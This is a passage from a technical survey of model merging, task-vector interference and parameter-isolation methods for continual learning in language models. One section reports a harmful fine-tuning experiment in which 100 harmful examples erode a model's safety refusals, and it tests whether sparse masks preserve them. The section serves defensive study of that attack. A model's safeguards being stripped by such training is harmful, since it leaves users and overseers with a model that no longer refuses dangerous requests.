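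The blocks prevent the remaining changes from bunching together in a few parts of a matrix. If the densities add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable, and the method keeps it as small as possible. These are the average scores, with the density that TIES and CABS used:

| Models merged | Density | Best individual model for each task | Task arithmetic | TIES | CABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
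| RoBERTa, 2 tasks | 10% | 85.30 | 80.15 | 80.20 | 81.49 |
| RoBERTa, 4 tasks | 10% | 87.42 | 79.55 | 77.43 | 81.70 |
| RoBERTa, 6 tasks | 10% | 83.54 | 66.56 | 65.46 | 69.62 |
| Mistral-7B, 2 models | 25% | 76.30 | 76.02 | 75.89 | 76.50 |

CABS scored 1.3 to 3.1 points higher than task arithmetic on RoBERTa, but with six tasks it was still 14 points below the individual models. The two Mistral models had nearly equal averages before merging (75.69 and 75.86), and no method lowered performance much when merging them. The Mistral merge and the merges of four and six tasks used one scaling factor for all deltas, so their gains can't come from scaling each task separately.

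Removing overlap accounts for only part of the gain. On Mistral, keeping the largest changes in each delta left 71% overlap and gave a score of 75.77. Eliminating the overlap raised the score to 76.21. Using blocks alone raised it to 76.24, even with 59% overlap, and combining the two gave 76.50.

In a cleaner test on RoBERTa, Yang and colleagues used random masks that each kept 50% of the changes, and varied the overlap between masks from 0% to 100%. Accuracy generally fell as overlap rose. They attribute this to conflicts, but it could also be because overlapping masks distort the total change more. Suppose two tasks change a weight by 0.03 and 0.02, and scaling doubles the remaining changes to make up for the half that was dropped. Without masking, the total change is 0.05. Identical masks give 0.10 or 0, while masks that don't overlap give 0.06 or 0.04, which is much closer to 0.05.

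If two tasks change a weight by 0.03 and −0.02, the full sum is 0.01. Identical masks give 0.02 or 0, while separate masks give 0.06 or −0.04. Separate masks therefore approximate the full sum better when the two changes have the same sign and worse when they have opposite signs. Measuring the effect of overlap separately for these two groups of weights would show which explanation is right.

### A layer with four weights

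A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why orthogonal deltas can conflict. Update A adds 1 to the first entry of the top row of its matrix, and update B subtracts 1 from the second entry. The updates share no weights. Their effects on the first output are:

| Input | Effect of A | Effect of B | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

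If task A's inputs look like (1, 0) and task B's like (0, 1), the merge preserves both skills perfectly. If task A's inputs look like (1, 1), B's update cancels everything learned for A. Applying only the current task's mask would avoid this, but that requires identifying the task first.

Updates can also overlap completely and do no harm. Suppose one update adds 1 to both entries of the top row, and another adds 1 to the first entry and subtracts 1 from the second. The first update has no effect on the input (1, −1), and the second has none on (1, 1). If the first task's inputs are (1, 1) and the second task's are (1, −1), neither update affects the other task, even though they change the second entry in opposite directions.

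The earlier formula for small changes leads to the same conclusion. With H as the table of curvatures of one task's loss,

change in loss = change from A alone + change from B alone + A · HB

Separate masks remove only the diagonal entries of H from the last term, because those entries multiply two changes to the same weight. The off-diagonal entries, which multiply changes to different weights, remain.

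Suppose task A needs the first output for (1, 1) to rise by 1, and its loss is half the squared error. The loss starts at 0.5. Update A alone lowers it to 0, and update B alone raises it to 2. Adding these two changes to the starting loss predicts 1.5 for the merged model, but the last term, for the interaction between the updates, is −1, so the true loss is 0.5. The harm comes from B's own effect on task A's inputs, and the interaction reduces the loss.

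Updates in different layers can also interact. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by a single weight of 1, and each update raises one of those weights to 1.5. For an input of 1, either update alone raises the output by 0.5. Adding their effects would give an output of 2, but the merged model outputs 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Doubling the first update raises the first weight to 2, which increases the second update's effect on the output from 0.75 to 1, even though the updates share no weights.

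### Measuring interaction in language models

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far the effects of two updates depart from simple addition. They merged pairs of LoRA updates trained for tasks such as mathematics, code and safety, using 36 combinations of scaling factors. A language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. For each token, the researchers predicted the merged model's score as

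predicted score = score with A alone + score with B alone − original score

The interaction ratio is the difference between the merged model's actual probabilities and those predicted by adding the updates' separate effects, divided by the difference between the merged model and the original. The first difference is measured with a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The ratio is zero if the effects add up exactly.

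A shorter delta might seem to interact less just because it changes the model less, so the researchers rescaled all the deltas to the same length. They also compared two pairs that shared the same code update. These are the ratios for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Type of prompt | Code and mathematics | Code and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% |
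| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% |

On code prompts, the code update interacted much more with the safety update than with the mathematics update, but this was not the case on mathematics prompts. A number calculated from the weights alone can't reflect this difference between prompts, since the weights are the same for every prompt. The gap on code and instruction prompts also appeared in two larger models and in a small model with full fine-tuning.

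A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean damage. Two updates trained for the same task with different random seeds had an average ratio of 9.3% on code prompts. That was higher than the ratio for the code and safety updates, though two versions of one skill should hardly conflict. Random updates of the same length had ratios of at most 0.5%.

The measured interaction also depended on the prompt's format. On 60 public code prompts, the ratio for code and safety was 6.9 points higher than for code and mathematics. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template used in training, the gap shrank to 0.3 points, so testing only in that format would have hidden the interaction. In a chat template not used in training, the gap was 12.5 points.

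Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the smaller gap to how the ratio is calculated. The training template made the updates' overall effect on the outputs about 13 times as large but did not shrink the interaction, so the interaction became a much smaller share of the total. For a product that always uses that template, the smaller share may be the more relevant figure.

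It is also unclear whether the interaction made the models worse at programming. Zhu and colleagues compared how far the two pairs' scores on two programming tests departed from simple addition. The pairs differed by 4.1 points on one test (95% interval −2.4 to 12.6) and by about zero on the other.

### Removing the interaction does not repair a failed merge

Zhu also tracked the interaction through the model, measuring it at each layer as the part of the merged model's internal state that the sum of the two updates' separate effects doesn't explain. About 69% of it came from earlier layers, and the later layers amplified it. When Zhu erased it at an early layer, the following layers rebuilt it almost exactly. The two-layer example shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

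Zhu then erased the interaction in merged models whose performance had collapsed. In the small model, erasing it at the last layer left the code score exactly the same, and erasing it at any other layer did not repair the model either. In a model with 7 billion weights, erasing it recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. Zhu concludes that each update's own effects caused the collapse, not their interaction. This matches the four-weight example, where B harmed task A and the interaction contributed nothing to the harm.

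All these updates were dense, so the experiments don't show how much sparse updates with separate masks would interact. They do suggest that preventing interaction wouldn't be enough, because one task's update can harm another task by itself.

### Which measures predict lost accuracy?

Comparing directions can reveal conflicts that comparing individual weights misses. Each rank-one piece of a delta responds to one direction in the input and changes the output in one direction. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, calls these directions task singular vectors and uses them to measure and reduce interference between tasks. In the four-weight example, A and B change the output in the same direction, so comparing output directions reveals a possible conflict. But they respond to different input directions and conflict only if an input contains both, so predicting a conflict requires information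 about the data.

Zhu and colleagues examined several measures based on the weights, including overlap between singular directions and the share of changes with opposite signs. They report that these measures failed to predict how new pairs of updates would interact.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tried to predict accuracy directly. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and calculated how much of the individual models' accuracy each merge kept. They then combined 28 measures into a weighted score and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. No single measure was enough to predict the result. The most consistent predictors were measures that compared the two tasks' gradients, perhaps because gradients depend on the data as well as the weights.

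The same measure could even have opposite effects under different merging methods. This conflicts with *Will it Merge?* (2026), which treats mergeability as a trait of the individual update. Zhou and colleagues argue that mergeability also depends on the other update and the merging method.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, June 2026) found that the angle between two adapters' updates weakly predicted how well the merged adapter answered factual questions. But this is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the merged Llama models answered only about one question in 190 correctly, which left almost no performance to predict.

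*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes forecasting the result of merging adapters after only the first 10% of their training. It defines retention as the share of an adapter's improvement that survives merging. If the original model scores 40, the adapter 60 and the merged model 55, retention is 75%. The paper's predictor, MergeProbe, uses early weight changes, gradients and internal activations to determine whether to merge adapters, prune them or keep them separate.

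The reported average retention is 91.4% for MergeProbe and 77.0% for TIES. These figures come from a simulator and pilot runs, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the expected ordering. Much of MergeProbe's advantage comes from being allowed not to merge, since retention fell to 80.3% when it had to merge everything directly.

The table shows how well the tested measures worked. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

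| Measure | What it had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the deltas, which is 0 if they are orthogonal | Interaction ratio in nine new pairs (Zhu) | Correlation of 0.25 |
| Size of the interaction inside the model | Interaction ratio in nine new pairs (Zhu) | Correlation of 0.63–0.65 |
| Interaction ratio | Which of four merging methods best preserved performance (Zhu) | No reliable signal |
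| Distance between the internal states of the merged and individual models | Which of four merging methods best preserved performance (Zhu) | Correlation of −0.8 to −1.0 |
| 28 measures combined | Share of accuracy kept in image tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.45–0.70 |

The distance between internal states did best, but that result covers only four methods, and a random ranking of four would be perfect one time in 24. Calculating the distance also requires the merged model, so it can diagnose a bad merge only after merging. Among measures available before merging, the combined score has the best evidence that it predicts accuracy. Its correlation of 0.45–0.70 accounts for about 20–49% of the variation. The score might help in choosing which pairs to try first, but it is too weak a predictor to replace testing the merged model.

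## Does giving each task its own weights prevent forgetting?

Giving each task its own weights can completely prevent forgetting, but only if the model identifies the current task and switches off the weights that belong to later tasks. Language models normally use all their weights for every prompt. Separate weights then usually reduce forgetting but don't guarantee that old abilities survive.

### How PackNet keeps an old task intact

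Mallya and Lazebnik introduced PackNet in 2018, for image classifiers. It handles each new task in four steps:

1. Train all the weights that are still free.
2. Set the smallest of them to zero, which frees them for later tasks.
3. Retrain the remaining ones to repair the damage.
4. Freeze those weights permanently and record which task they belong to.

The next task repeats these steps with the freed weights. It can use the frozen weights of earlier tasks but can't change them.

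Freezing a task's weights would not by itself preserve its outputs. Suppose a unit has four weights. Task 1 uses the first two, frozen at 0.5 and −0.3, and the others are set to zero. For the input (2, 1, 4, 3), the unit outputs 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. Training on task 2 then changes the third weight to 0.2. The same input now gives 0.7 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.5, although task 1's weights have not changed.

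PackNet avoids this by applying a mask when the network runs. Here a mask controls which weights the network uses, as well as which ones may change. For task 1, the mask sets the third weight back to zero, and the output is exactly 0.7 again. If every unit in the first layer gives its old output, the second layer receives its old inputs, and so on up to the final answer.

The guarantee holds only if each input comes with a task label and everything else that affects the output stays fixed. Many image classifiers contain normalization layers that keep running averages of the values passing through them. If training on task 2 updates those averages, task 1's outputs change even with the right mask. Training on task 2 can also change a shared output layer, so each task usually has its own.

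### Running out of weights

If every task keeps a share r of the weights that are still free, the share left after n tasks is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 25%:

| Task | Weights it keeps | Still free afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 23.7% |

The network never fills up under this rule, but the fifth task gets less than a third as many weights as the first, and a tenth would get only 1.9% of the network's weights. The frozen weights can make up for this if they happen to be useful to later tasks, so task order matters.

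PackNet takes less storage than a separate copy of the model for each task. It labels each weight to record which task it belongs to. With five tasks, each label needs three bits, so the labels for a model with 7 billion weights take about 2.6 GB. Separate 16-bit copies would take 14 GB per task.

### Masks over shared weights

Some related methods avoid the capacity limit by letting tasks share weights. Piggyback keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a mask for each task that switches some of them off. SupSup does the same with fixed random weights. If the task isn't specified, SupSup looks for the mask that gives the most confident output. Winning SubNetworks trains both weights and masks, and the mask for a new task can include selected frozen weights from earlier tasks.

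| Method | What it trains | Which weights tasks share | Mask storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | Free weights | Later tasks use all earlier ones | One owner label per weight |
| Piggyback | Masks only | Any pretrained weight | 1 bit per weight per task |
| SupSup | Masks only | Any random weight | 1 bit per weight per task |
| Winning SubNetworks | Weights and masks | Later tasks choose among earlier ones | Up to 1 bit per weight per task |

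None of these methods forgets a task when given the right mask, but a network can still have learned the task badly in the first place. *SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) lists earlier results on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, split into ten tasks. When the task was known, SupSup averaged 40.3% and Winning SubNetworks 49.4%, compared with 82.1% for a network trained on all ten tasks together. The scores come from different papers, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much separate training lowers the scores.

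### What changes when nobody names the task

Users rarely tell a language model which task they are giving it, and one prompt may need several skills, such as summarising a report and then writing a database query about it. The model therefore normally runs with every task's update applied, and the updates can interfere even though they change different weights.

The SPARS experiments show how much can depend on the task label. SPARS freezes the weights that matter most to earlier tasks and lets most of the others change. It doesn't switch off later changes when the network returns to an old task. The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in five tasks and on TinyImageNet in ten:

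| Average accuracy | Task known | Task unknown |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SPARS | 89.4% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10, all tasks trained together | 98.5% | 92.0% |
| TinyImageNet, SPARS | 61.6% | 36.1% |
| TinyImageNet, all tasks trained together | 82.1% | 59.5% |

Part of each drop comes from having more classes to choose from, not from forgetting. Without the task label, the network has to choose among all 200 TinyImageNet classes instead of 20. The jointly trained network lost 23 points from this alone, almost as much as the 25 that SPARS lost. On CIFAR-10, however, the jointly trained network lost 6 points and SPARS lost 30, so the extra classes can explain only a small part of SPARS's drop there.

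Without labels, accuracy on earlier TinyImageNet tasks ended about 15 points below its peak on average, despite the frozen weights. Freezing 700,000 weights per later task instead of 100,000 hardly changed overall accuracy (36.1% against 36.0%). SPARS often selected the same weights for different tasks, so it never restricted more than 27% of the network. Aldaajani and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00001 for everything except the final layer, so small updates may have helped protect old tasks.

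### Lottery Ticket Adaptation

Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024), in *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, tested isolation in language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Their method, LoTA, works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune all the weights on the task, usually for one pass through the data.
2. Make a mask of the 10% of weights that changed most.
3. Reset the model and train it again, changing only the weights in the mask.

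For a second task, an extension called LoTTO repeats the procedure but excludes every weight the first task changed, so the two masks don't overlap. Unlike PackNet, LoTTO always runs the model with both updates applied.

LoTA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on single tasks. In instruction following, Mistral-7B had a win rate (the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4's own) of 19.0% with either method and 15.3% with LoRA. On GSM8K, it scored 59.3% with LoTA, 59.8% with full fine-tuning and 57.0% with LoRA. The baselines are stronger than in many of these comparisons because the researchers tuned the settings for full fine-tuning and LoRA, then reused the full fine-tuning settings for LoTA.

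They then trained Mistral on instructions first and on something else second:

| Second task | First update | Second update | Win rate afterwards | Second-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Full | Full | 15.2 | 58.3 |
| GSM8K | Full | LoRA | 14.1 | 55.5 |
| GSM8K | Full | LoTA | 15.9 | 54.2 |
| GSM8K | LoTA | Full | 17.7 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K | LoTA | LoTTO | 17.8 | 59.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | Full | Full | 0.2 | 82.3 |
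| Commonsense reasoning | LoTA | LoTTO | 16.5 | 83.7 |
| Mathematics, science and database queries | Full | Full | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics, science and database queries | LoTA | Full | 11.5 | 75.4 |
| Mathematics, science and database queries | LoTA | LoTTO | 15.9 | 73.8 |

Training with LoTA and then LoTTO preserved far more earlier learning than two rounds of full fine-tuning did, and the model learned the new task about as well. It also did better than the standard remedy of mixing old data into the new. Full fine-tuning on GSM8K with some instruction data mixed in gave a win rate of 16.3 and a score of 55.5.

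Keeping the weights separate may not be the main reason for the reduced forgetting, though. On GSM8K, the win rate was 17.7 when the second update was dense and could overwrite any weight, and 17.8 when LoTTO kept the two updates on separate weights. There, it mattered more that the first update was sparse. Panda and colleagues argue that if few weights hold a skill, later training is less likely to need them. But full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight whether it needs to or not, so that can't be the whole explanation.

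LoTTO had a larger effect on the mixture of three tasks, where it raised the win rate from 11.5 to 15.9 and lowered the new-task score by 1.6 points. Its second update was both sparse and separate from the first, so either property could have helped. Testing a second mask of the same density that overlaps with the first would show how much separation adds.

The near-zero win rates probably overstate what the model lost. Commonsense questions have short answers, so a model trained on them may start answering every request in a word or two, and GPT-4 would almost never pick such short answers as better. If so, LoTTO mostly preserved the model's way of answering rather than a skill that full fine-tuning had erased.

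### Room for how many tasks?

Panda and colleagues estimate that LoTTO has room for 100 tasks if each changes 1% of the weights. Their main experiments changed 10% per task, which leaves room for ten. Going down to 1% reduced the win rate on instruction following from 19.0 to 13.1, or to 17.4 when they narrowed the mask in two stages. None of their sequences had more than two rounds of training, so they didn't test what happens as the free weights run out.

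The weights selected for different tasks also tend to be the same, so the researchers made one mask for GSM8K, outside the weights used for instructions, and reused it for the other second tasks. In a long sequence, however, later tasks would have to use weights that wouldn't otherwise be selected for them. The choice of weights matters, since a random mask lowered performance on instruction following by 20% in relative terms.

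Storing a LoTA update takes 40 bits for each changed weight, 32 for its value and 8 for its position. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 3.5 GB if 10% of them change, compared with 28 GB for a full 32-bit copy. Training takes longer than full fine-tuning because LoTA has to find the mask first. Using only a tenth of the data to find it lowered performance by 4.2%.

### Refusals after harmful training

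Panda and colleagues also tested whether isolation protects refusals. Their instruction-tuned Mistral refused 93.1% of the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it refused only 19.1%. When they used LoTA for the instruction training and LoTTO for the harmful examples, it still refused 63.4%.

The higher refusal rate may only show that the second update learned less, since learning from harmful examples means learning not to refuse. The mask came from GSM8K, and weights that suit mathematics may be poorly suited to learning harmful answers. The test also doesn't show whether refusals would survive training on harmless data, which is the more common problem.

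A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose such a mask on its customers' training. Panda and colleagues point out that the mask would not stop anyone who has the weights, because they could train without it.

### Training apart, then combining

LoTTO can keep two masks separate because training on the second task starts after training on the first has finished. If different people train the updates at the same time and merge them later, nobody knows which weights to avoid. Panda and colleagues therefore used TIES to merge LoTA updates whose masks could overlap.

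Merging the instruction and GSM8K updates gave a win rate of 15.1 and a GSM8K score of 58.4 with LoTA, compared with 6.9 and 59.1 with full fine-tuning. Adding a third update for summarising conversations left LoTA with the better win rate (13.1 against 7.6) but a lower average on the other two tasks (46.6 against 49.7).

The low win rates of the dense merges partly reflect which TIES setting the researchers chose to report. They tried many and reported one that did well on the other task while keeping some instruction following. (The paper's introduction gives averages of 38.5% for LoTA and 36.7% for full fine-tuning as merging results, but these match the sequential experiment. The merging scores average 36.8% and 33.0%.) Sparse training seems to have helped merging even without separate weights, as it did in the GSM8K sequence.

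### A lock that moves during training

A mask made before training may protect the wrong weights later on. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind sparse memory finetuning, address this with Evolving Parameter Isolation (EPI) in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*. EPI keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, rescales these averages within each layer, and locks the 1% of weights with the highest rescaled averages across the model. Every 500 steps it chooses again which weights to lock. At any time the other 99% can change, so the final update is dense.

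To measure forgetting, the researchers trained models on mathematics, then programming, then logic questions, and finally general instructions and dialogue. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with forgetting as a relative drop averaged over the tasks:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks mixed together | 55.6% | 9.4% |
| Tasks in randomly grouped stages | 56.9% | 7.9% |
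| Fixed 1% of weights locked | 59.2% | 5.1% |
| EPI | 61.8% | 4.7% |

Locking any chosen 1% of the weights accounted for most of the drop in forgetting, and moving the lock reduced forgetting by only another half a point. EPI had a larger advantage in task scores, averaging 7.98 on a 10-point scale across all the tasks, compared with 7.68 for the fixed lock. Adding EPI's rescaling to the fixed lock raised its score to 7.82, so nearly half of EPI's lead came from ranking the weights better.

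The forgetting figures are also hard to interpret. They include a loss on dialogue, which was trained in the last stage, so no later training could have caused it. They also include a result for a model trained on all the tasks at once, which had no earlier task to forget.

The set of locked weights changed during training. Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between the first mask and the current one by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in at least one. The overlap was 78.3% a quarter of the way through training and 44.7% at the end. At the end, about 62% of the weights locked at the start were still locked, because two masks of 100 weights that share 62 cover 138 in total, and 62 is 45% of 138. So it doesn't follow that training replaced more than half of the weights locked at the start, as Lin and colleagues conclude.

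It is unclear why EPI would protect earlier tasks. Its running average multiplies old values by 0.99 at every step, so a gradient from 500 steps ago counts for less than 1% as much as the latest one. Well into a new task, EPI therefore locks the weights with the largest gradients on that task, regardless of which weights matter for earlier tasks. This might still reduce forgetting, since training the weights with the largest new-task gradients often increased it in the mask experiments described earlier. But it would do so by limiting training on the new task, not by reserving weights for earlier ones.

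EPI adds nothing to the finished model. During training it stores one extra number per weight, which takes about 32 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at 32-bit precision.

### Separate weights for different kinds of thinking

In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the weights by type of thinking instead of by task. They use the six categories of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that includes memory, analysis and creation. For each category, they select the weights with the largest gradients. During training, a classifier assigns each example to a category, and only that category's weights change. Nobody has to label the prompts when people use the model.

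The six sets of weights overlap by less than 0.002% on average, which Jiang and colleagues take as evidence that the model already keeps these kinds of thinking apart. But an overlap this small could arise by chance, since two random masks that each cover 0.4% of the weights would share only 0.0016% of all weights. The gradients also come from asking the model to name an instruction's category, not carry it out.

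The team trained a small Qwen model on 1.4 million instructions. Its average score on five tests rose from 26.9% to 38.9%, compared with 27.8% for LoRA and 24.2% for full fine-tuning. Training randomly chosen weights gave 26.0%, so the choice of weights evidently mattered for learning.

Some of these gains may not reflect new knowledge. On CMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, the original model scored 0.02%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the scoring program probably couldn't read its answers. The rise to 28.9% may mostly reflect a change in answer format. The scores for full fine-tuning and for PiSSA, a LoRA variant, are identical on all five tests, which suggests a copying error. All methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate that worked best for LoRA in Panda and colleagues' experiments.

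Retention is easier to see on GSM8K. Full fine-tuning lowered the score from 66.9% to 39.3%, while Jiang and colleagues' method raised it slightly, to 67.6%. But LoRA scored 68.1%, so preventing the loss didn't require separate weights for each kind of thinking.

### What tasks lose by not sharing

Giving each task its own weights limits how much tasks can help each other as well as how much they interfere. In PackNet, a later task can build on what earlier ones learned, but an earlier task can never improve through later training. Isolation also preserves mistakes, because if the first dataset teaches a model an outdated rule and a later one corrects it, the weights that learned the old rule stay frozen and the new update has to counteract them by changing other weights.

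In the LoTTO experiments, isolating each task's weights usually lowered scores only slightly. The model scored 59.1 on GSM8K, compared with 59.8 for a model fine-tuned on that task alone. With three new tasks at once, it scored 73.8, compared with 77.0 for fine-tuning on those tasks alone. However, the mask had been made for only one of the three, and two rounds of full fine-tuning also fell short, at 75.0. Isolation could lower scores more on a task with very few examples, which might have more to gain from related skills.
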